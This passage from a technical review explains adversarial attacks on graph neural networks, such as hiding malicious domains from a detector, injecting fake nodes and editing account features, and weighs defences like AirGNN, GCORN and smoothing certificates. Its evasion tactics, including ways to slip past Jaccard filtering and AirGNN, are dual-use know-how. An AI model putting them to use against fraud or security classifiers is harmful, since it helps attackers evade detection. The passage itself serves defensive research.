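The recommender example is also partly targeted, because the attacker wants more people to see certain political content. A uniform vector can serve this purpose because it pushes every node it reaches in the same direction. The attacker would measure success by the number of users who see the content, so many of the errors counted in the experiments would be irrelevant.

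Some attacks do damage without causing any errors, so accuracy doesn't measure their effect. Dang and colleagues change edges to lower the model's confidence while keeping its predicted classes the same. In their example, a fraudster's fraud score drops from 99% to 60%, which is too low for the bank to act on automatically, so a member of staff has to review the case.

### An attack on a domain detector

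In MintA, an attack by Nazzal and colleagues, the attacker changes their own domains so that they pass as harmless, and chooses each change to help the neighbouring domains as well. When Nazzal and colleagues applied an existing attack to linked domains one at a time, it succeeded more than 80% of the time on a single domain. But its overall success fell sharply as they attacked more domains, because a change that helped one could expose another.

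The researchers tested MintA on a published detector, with an attacker who owns 100 domains. In one version, they registered the domains themselves. These domains hosted no real attacks, and the detector flagged only about 30 of them beforehand. In the other version, they used linked domains already labelled as malicious in the data. The table gives averages over 30 trials in which MintA changed only features.

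| | Newly registered domains | Known malicious domains |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged before the attack | 29.6 | 93.3 |
| Of these, no longer flagged | 23.7 | 71.8 |
| Newly flagged because of the attack | 9.2 | 1.3 |
| Flagged after the attack | 15.1 | 22.8 |

The attack hid about four in five of the flagged domains. In the first version, it also caused nine previously unflagged domains to be flagged, so the total number flagged fell only by half. The only real restriction was that the attack could change just five features, because the limit on the size of the changes let each of them move across its whole range.

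MintA also affected other people's domains. Among the direct neighbours of the attacker's domains, the detector stopped flagging about 29 and started flagging about 7 harmless ones. That is roughly one changed prediction for every three edited domains, compared with seven errors per edited node for the GCN on Cora. MintA is designed to avoid such side effects, so the two numbers measure different things, but the gap is still a reason not to assume that rates from citation networks apply elsewhere.

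The study by Nazzal and colleagues is more realistic than the experiments on citation networks, but it covers only one detector and a graph merged from two sources. They had no data on which domains a real attacker owned, and companies that sell such detectors do not disclose how they work.

### Rewiring edges

An attacker with a few accounts could also change those accounts' links. Wang, Li and Zhou cite earlier work for the claim that attacks on features are much less effective than attacks on edges, and give this as a reason to study edges.

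Adding an edge has an advantage over changing a feature, because a new edge brings a neighbour's whole feature vector into a node's average, while a changed feature alters a single entry. But attacking features may achieve more per hour of work, since an attacker can rewrite a whole profile after one login but needs another person's consent for each new friendship. Wang, Li and Zhou allow for such differences by assigning each edge its own level of effort.

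In the domain study, changing features hid about 80% of the flagged domains, while changing edges on the same detector hid between 53% and 74%, depending on the type of link. Links to IP addresses worked worst for the newly registered domains, because the attacker had few addresses to choose from. Changing features and name similarity together had the largest effect, hiding 92% of the flagged domains in the first version. The budgets for features and edges were not equivalent, but the results do not support a general rule that feature attacks are weak.

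Rewiring also requires little knowledge of the model. When Dang and colleagues tested 100 attacks, changing a target's edges at random lowered the model's confidence by 0.24, while their own method, which uses the model's gradients, lowered it by 0.36.

### Adding new nodes

Tao and colleagues prefer to add nodes, because opening a new account requires no access to another person's account. In their experiments, the attacker adds one node with one edge for each target and calculates the new node's features with a surrogate GNN. After the attack, a GCN misclassified 100% of the targets on a Reddit graph, 98.6% on a graph of Amazon products and 94.98% on Citeseer. They attacked every node in turn, so these figures include targets that the model had already misclassified.

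The new account still has to connect to someone, and although following a user may not need permission, becoming a friend does. Lyu and colleagues tested an attacker that cannot link to the target directly and has to go through nodes around it. With five new nodes, the success rate of ATAG-LLM fell from 73.2% to 32.1% on fitness items and from 25.1% to 19.3% on books.

In the attack by Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, the attacker adds nodes before training to lower the accuracy of the whole model. The attacker gives these nodes features drawn from existing nodes of a chosen class and queries the model to search for the best links. The table shows the accuracy (in %) of a GNN that uses text embeddings.

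| Dataset | No attack | 1% new nodes | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.0 | 74.0 | 65.8 | 62.0 |
| Pubmed | 71.7 | 60.8 | 48.4 | 42.1 |
| WikiCS | 76.3 | 71.7 | 64.6 | 61.4 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 75.4 | 72.0 | 68.2 | 66.6 |
| ogbn-products | 83.5 | 79.0 | 74.3 | 69.1 |

With 1% new nodes, the loss was between 3.5 and 10.9 points. On Cora it was 7.0 points, close to the 7.1 that a GCN lost in 2020 when GC-RWCS chose 1% of existing nodes to edit. The models and the attackers' knowledge differ too much for a precise comparison, and adding nodes before training affects what the model learns. But the similar losses suggest that attackers who can't get into existing accounts could do comparable damage with new ones, provided they can query the model. The meta-reviewer's objection applies here too, since adding 5% to Pubmed means adding almost 1,000 fake papers.

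The better attack depends on the attacker's goal. Tao and colleagues' method lets the attacker choose the target and is almost certain to succeed, but it requires a new account for each target. Editing the features of well-placed accounts causes several errors per edited account, but the attacker has little control over which accounts are affected.

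## What protects a model against a few corrupted nodes?

A classifier that ignored the links would limit an attacker who edits 1% of the nodes to causing errors on that 1%, but it would lose the accuracy that the links add. Defences try to keep most of that accuracy. Some limit how far a bad feature spreads, and others limit how much the model's output can change. Certificates prove that a given prediction cannot change.

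### Defences that clean the edges

Most research on defending GNNs deals with attacks that change edges. *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues, 2024) describes the lack of work on feature attacks as a significant gap. Among the standard defences, GNN-SVD replaces the adjacency matrix with a simpler approximation that filters out unusual edges, GNN-Jaccard deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features, and GNNGuard prunes suspicious edges.

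The attacks by Ma and colleagues don't change any edges. GNN-SVD uses only the adjacency matrix, so it produces the same cleaned graph before and after the attack, and the edited features still spread along that graph's edges.

GNN-Jaccard can react to the attack because it compares features. The Jaccard similarity of two papers is the number of words they share divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. If two linked papers contain 20 words each and share 6, their similarity is 6/34, or 0.18. If the attacker adds 14 words to one paper that the other lacks, the similarity falls to 6/48, or 0.125. A defence that deletes edges with a similarity below 0.05 would keep this edge.

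In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, GNNGuard was the best defence on the citation networks. With it, the model misclassified 5.01% of targets on average in evasion attacks that changed one edge per target. On Chameleon, a graph in which linked nodes often belong to different classes, GNNGuard deleted every edge, so the edge attacks caused no errors but the model no longer used the graph.

### Residual connections and abnormal features

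AirGNN is a model designed for nodes with abnormal features. Liu, Ding and colleagues, in *Graph Neural Networks with Adaptive Residual* (2021), began by studying residual connections, which many deep GNNs use to stop a node's own features from fading away. In a model called APPNP, each step mixes the neighbours' vectors with the node's input vector:

new X_i = (1 − α) Σ_j Â_ij X_j + α X_i^in

Here Â contains the original GCN weights, and α is the same for every node. Liu and colleagues replaced the features of 10% of the nodes with random noise and varied the number of layers in three types of GNN. Without residual connections, extra layers improved accuracy on the noisy nodes up to a point, because their neighbours' features corrected the noise, but too many layers lowered accuracy on the normal nodes. With residual connections, normal nodes generally gained from extra layers, but noisy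 nodes gained little, because the connections add a node's own features back in at every step, whether those features are good or noisy.

### How AirGNN limits an outlier

AirGNN sets the strength of the residual connection separately for each node. An ordinary neural network first turns each node's features into a vector X_i^in. The model then repeats these three operations:

A_i = Σ_j Â_ij X_j

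β_i = max(1 − t/‖A_i − X_i^in‖, 0)

new X_i = (1 − β_i) X_i^in + β_i A_i

The double bars denote the length of a vector, and t is a fixed threshold. If a node's input differs greatly from the version computed from its neighbourhood, β_i is close to 1 and the neighbourhood's version dominates. If the two differ by less than t, β_i is 0 and the node keeps its input.

The last line is equivalent to A_i plus a correction towards the node's own input, and the length of that correction never exceeds t, however extreme the input is. Suppose an account has one feature, its neighbourhood gives A_i = 1, and t is 0.5. With an input of 10, β_i is 0.944 and the new value is 1.5. With an input of 100, β_i rises to 0.995 and the new value is still 1.5. An APPNP step with α = 0.1 would give 1.9 and 10.9 for the same inputs.

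The cap comes from how AirGNN penalises differences between a node's input and its output. APPNP in effect minimises the squared difference, which penalises large deviations so heavily that the output stays close even to an absurd input. Liu and colleagues penalise the length of the difference instead, so moving ten times as far from the input makes the penalty ten times as large rather than a hundred times.

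An attacker should therefore gain less from raising the perturbation strength λ from 1 to 10. But the first step still passes an edited node's full vector to its neighbours, and later steps have to smooth it away. Liu and colleagues prove that the repeated steps converge to the solution of their optimisation problem, but they use only 10 steps in their experiments.

### Tests of AirGNN

In one test, Liu and colleagues trained models on clean data and then gave random features to between 1% and 30% of the nodes. On all three citation networks, AirGNN classified the noisy nodes more accurately than GCN, GAT, APPNP and GCNII (a deeper GCN variant). It also improved accuracy on the normal nodes. This matters more against an untargeted attack, which causes most of its errors on nodes it did not edit. However, random noise does not push predictions towards a chosen class as ε does.

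In another test, Nettack changed up to 80 features for each of 40 target nodes. AirGNN's advantage grew with the number of changed features, but this test measured accuracy only on the attacked nodes.

The table shows the average residual weight, 1 − β_i, in the last step. A low value means that the model makes little use of the node's own input.

| Dataset | Random noise, altered nodes | Random noise, normal nodes | Nettack, altered nodes | Nettack, normal nodes |
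|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.013 | 0.078 |
| Citeseer | 0.012 | 0.193 | 0.070 | 0.311 |
| Pubmed | 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.041 | 0.174 |

Normal nodes have 16 to 38 times the residual weight of nodes altered with random noise, but only about 4 to 6 times that of nodes altered by Nettack. Deliberately chosen features are therefore harder to distinguish from normal ones than random noise is.

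*Empowering Graph Representation Learning with Test-Time Graph Transformation* (2022) repeated the noise test with GTRANS, which modifies the graph when the model runs, and reported results comparable to or better than AirGNN's. In *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024), AirGNN performed well on Cora and Citeseer when an attacker altered 5% of the edges, but its accuracy on Pubmed dropped noticeably under Nettack.

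AirGNN relies on linked nodes being alike. Liu and colleagues say they don't know how it performs on graphs where linked nodes differ.

### A bound on the change in output

Other defences make the whole model less sensitive to its input. Abbahaddou and colleagues define a model's expected vulnerability as the probability that its output changes by more than σ when the features change by at most B. For a GCN with L layers, they prove that

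vulnerability ≤ (B/σ) · ‖W_1‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖ · Σ_u ŵ_u

The norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which a weight matrix can lengthen a vector. The number ŵ_u is the sum of the weights of all walks of a fixed length from node u, which is L − 1 steps in the theorem, so the bound depends on the graph as well as the model. The proof first bounds how far the output can move, then applies Markov's inequality, which states that the probability that a positive quantity exceeds σ is at most its average divided by σ.

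The norms of the weight matrices multiply across layers. If each matrix can double the length of a vector, two layers can multiply a change by 4 and seven layers by 128.

The bound is often too loose to be a guarantee. The sum over nodes can be nearly as large as the number of nodes, and an upper bound above 1 on a probability rules nothing out. The bound also allows for changes to every node, so it does not get tighter when the attacker edits only 27.

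The same reasoning gives a more useful limit for one node and one attack set. In a GCN that takes a plain average, the change in node j's logits has a length of at most

‖W_1‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖ · ‖ε‖ · Σ_{i in S} [M^L]_ji

The sum is the attack weight from the InfMax analysis, but this limit does not assume random activations. Suppose all the norms are 1 and ε changes 28 features by 1 each, so its length is √28, or about 5.3. The gap between two logits can change by at most √2 times the length of the change in the logits. A node with a margin of 0.6 is then certain to keep its class only if the edited nodes supply less than 8% of its random-walk weight.

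Nodes with few neighbours are the hardest to protect in this way, and Ngo and colleagues suggest that future defences should prioritise them.

### GCORN

The GCORN (Graph Convolutional Orthonormal Robust Network) of Abbahaddou and colleagues reduces the bound by pushing each weight matrix towards being orthonormal. Multiplying by an orthonormal matrix never makes a vector longer, so stacking layers no longer amplifies a change. During training, every pass through the network repeatedly corrects the weights. In its simplest form, the correction is:

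new W = W (I + ½(I − WᵀW))

Here, I is the identity matrix. For a 1 × 1 matrix with the value 0.8, one correction gives 0.944 and a second gives 0.995. The amount of computation depends on the size of the hidden vectors and does not grow with the graph.

The link between the theorem and the method needs two qualifications. First, the theorem measures matrices with two other norms, which can exceed 1 even for an orthonormal matrix. Second, a smaller change in the logits helps only if the margins do not shrink with it. Halving the last layer's weights, for example, would halve both the change and the margins without altering any predicted class.

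The experiments therefore matter more than the bound. Abbahaddou and colleagues attacked the features with random noise, with PGD (a white-box gradient attack), and with Nettack on 40 targets. The table shows accuracy (in %) after each attack, with noise at the stronger of two levels.

| Dataset | Attack | GCN | AirGNN | GCORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Noise | 41.7 | 53.7 | 57.6 |
| Cora | PGD | 54.1 | 68.2 | 71.1 |
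| Cora | Nettack | 60.9 | 66.7 | 68.3 |
| Citeseer | Noise | 38.2 | 49.8 | 57.3 |
| Citeseer | PGD | 52.3 | 59.3 | 65.6 |
| Citeseer | Nettack | 55.8 | 67.5 | 77.5 |
| Pubmed | Noise | 60.1 | 62.4 | 65.8 |
| Pubmed | PGD | 66.1 | 70.8 | 72.3 |
| Pubmed | Nettack | 60.0 | 69.2 | 70.8 |
| ogbn-arxiv | Noise | 66.4 | 62.7 | 67.3 |
| ogbn-arxiv | PGD | 67.5 | 55.7 | 68.1 |
| ogbn-arxiv | Nettack | 49.2 | 56.7 | 55.8 |

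GCORN was more accurate than all five alternatives in 18 of 20 combinations of dataset and attack, counting both noise levels and a fifth dataset. Its advantage over the undefended GCN ranged from 22.5 points under Nettack on the fifth dataset, a network of co-authors, to 0.6 points under PGD on ogbn-arxiv, a larger citation network. AirGNN worked on small citation networks, but on ogbn-arxiv it did worse than the undefended GCN under both noise and PGD.

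These attacks are not limited to a few low-degree nodes, so the gains do not directly predict how well GCORN would work against GC-RWCS or *GAIM*. GCORN should still help, because it makes the model less sensitive whichever nodes the attacker edits.

Abbahaddou and colleagues also estimate vulnerability by sampling random changes within the budget, and GCORN had the lowest estimates in their tests on Cora and ogbn-arxiv. They present a lemma stating that expected robustness implies worst-case robustness. But a sampled estimate cannot guarantee worst-case robustness, because a random sample may almost never include the few changes an attacker would choose. The limit on how far the output can move, however, applies to every change within the budget.

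GCORN requires training a new model. Abbahaddou's 2025 thesis, *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, also describes RobustCRF, which adjusts the predictions of any trained GNN without retraining it. RobustCRF is based on the assumption that nearby inputs should receive similar predictions, and uses this to correct errors caused by an attack.

### Starting weights and training time

The norms at the end of training depend partly on where training began. Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, replace each norm in the bound for feature attacks with an expression that contains the norm of the initial weights and the number of training epochs (passes over the training data). After T epochs, the factor for layer i becomes

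2^T ‖W_i at the start‖ + 2^(T+1) ‖W_i at the optimum‖

Larger initial weights and longer training both raise the bound. The experiments use 300 epochs, and 2^300 is about 2 × 10^90, so the bound's numerical value has little practical meaning. Ennadir and colleagues note that a small learning rate makes the bound grow much more slowly.

The experiments support the direction of the effect, but only for attacks on edges. On Cora and Citeseer, accuracy under attack rose during training, peaked and then fell, while accuracy on clean data levelled off. Stopping training near the peak would therefore reduce clean accuracy only slightly. When the attacker altered 30% or 40% of the edges, changing the variance of the initial weights changed the drop in accuracy by 5 to 15 percentage points in some settings.

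The theorem is that study's only evidence on feature attacks. Smaller initial weights are easy to try, but setting them all to zero, which would minimise the bound, usually prevents the network from learning well.

### Attackers who know the defence

In all these experiments, it matters whether the attacker adapted to the defence. Ngo and colleagues cite a warning by Mujkanovic and colleagues that graph researchers are repeating a mistake from image research, where tests without adaptive attackers made unreliable defences look strong. In Ngo and colleagues' own benchmark, defences reduced the average misclassification rate under Nettack evasion attacks on the citation networks from 49.1% to 32.2%. The benchmark does not cover attacks designed to defeat a particular defence's mechanism, although optimising one attack, PR-BCD, against the defended model made only a marginal difference.

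An attacker might evade GNN-Jaccard by adding words that the neighbouring papers already contain, which raises the similarity. An attacker might evade AirGNN by editing several linked accounts in the same way, so that each looks normal beside the others. GC-RWCS instead avoids choosing nodes that neighbour each other, which may make its edited nodes easier for AirGNN to discount. An attack on AirGNN that fails with nodes chosen by GC-RWCS might therefore succeed with a cluster of linked nodes.

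Both countermeasures need only the graph and its features, so even an attacker who makes no queries to the model could use them. GCORN has no filter to evade, and testing it against PGD is more demanding than testing it on a fixed set of altered features because PGD is a white-box attack.

### Certificates for whole nodes

A robustness certificate covers every change within its budget, so a defender doesn't have to guess what an attacker will try. In some certificates, the budget is a number of changed features. Abbahaddou and colleagues use one of these, sparse randomized smoothing, which certifies a prediction against a given number of added and deleted features. On Cora, GCORN had a higher certified accuracy than a plain GCN at every budget they tested. However, to cover the 2020 attack, such a certificate would have to allow for 28 changes at each edited node within reach of the target.

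Certificates for whole nodes avoid this count by covering any change to the features of a few nodes. Abbahaddou and colleagues list randomized message-interception smoothing, a 2022 method by Scholten and colleagues, among the certificates for feature attacks. The method interrupts messages at random, so an edited node often has no effect on the target.

A defender can run the model many times and take a majority vote over the predictions. In each run, the defender deletes each edge with probability p and blanks each node's features with probability q. A blanked node still passes on what it receives from others. If no edited node's features reach the target in a run, that run gives the same prediction with or without the attack.

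Let Δ be the probability that the features of at least one edited node reach the target. The attack can lower the leading class's share of the votes by at most Δ and raise any other class's share by at most Δ. The prediction is therefore safe if

share of the leading class − share of the runner-up > 2Δ

In the example of the three friends, Ana is linked to Ben and Ben to Cleo. In a two-layer GNN, Cleo's features reach Ana only if the defender neither blanks them (probability q) nor deletes either edge (probability p for each), so Δ = (1 − q)(1 − p)². With p = 0.4 and q = 0.5, Δ = 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18. The table gives the result for each attack set of interest.

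| Edited accounts | Δ for Ana | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cleo | 0.18 | more than 0.36 |
| Ben | 0.30 | more than 0.60 |
| Ben and Cleo | 0.39 | more than 0.78 |
| Ana | 0.50 | impossible |

Δ for Ben and Cleo together is less than the sum of their separate values because neither can affect Ana's label without the edge between Ben and Ana. If 85% of the runs label Ana genuine and 15% label her a bot, the lead is 0.70. Her label is then safe from any change to Ben's features alone or Cleo's alone, but the certificate does not cover an attacker who changes both.

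The guarantee holds for any value of λ and for changes tailored to each node, because Δ depends only on the graph, p and q. It also holds against an attacker who knows the defence, if the attacker cannot predict the random deletions. It applies to the majority vote rather than to a single run. Because the defender must estimate the vote shares from a limited number of runs, the guarantee holds with a stated statistical confidence.

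Raising p and q lowers Δ, but the model must then classify from a damaged graph, which tends to reduce accuracy and narrow the lead. If the defender deleted every edge, no edited node could affect another, but the model would also lose the useful information that edges carry.

Certification is harder for deeper networks because an edited node can reach more targets. With seven layers, it can reach many more, often along several paths, and deleting one edge no longer blocks it. Two separate two-step paths from Cleo to Ana would raise Δ from 0.18 to 0.30, the same value as if Cleo were Ana's direct friend.
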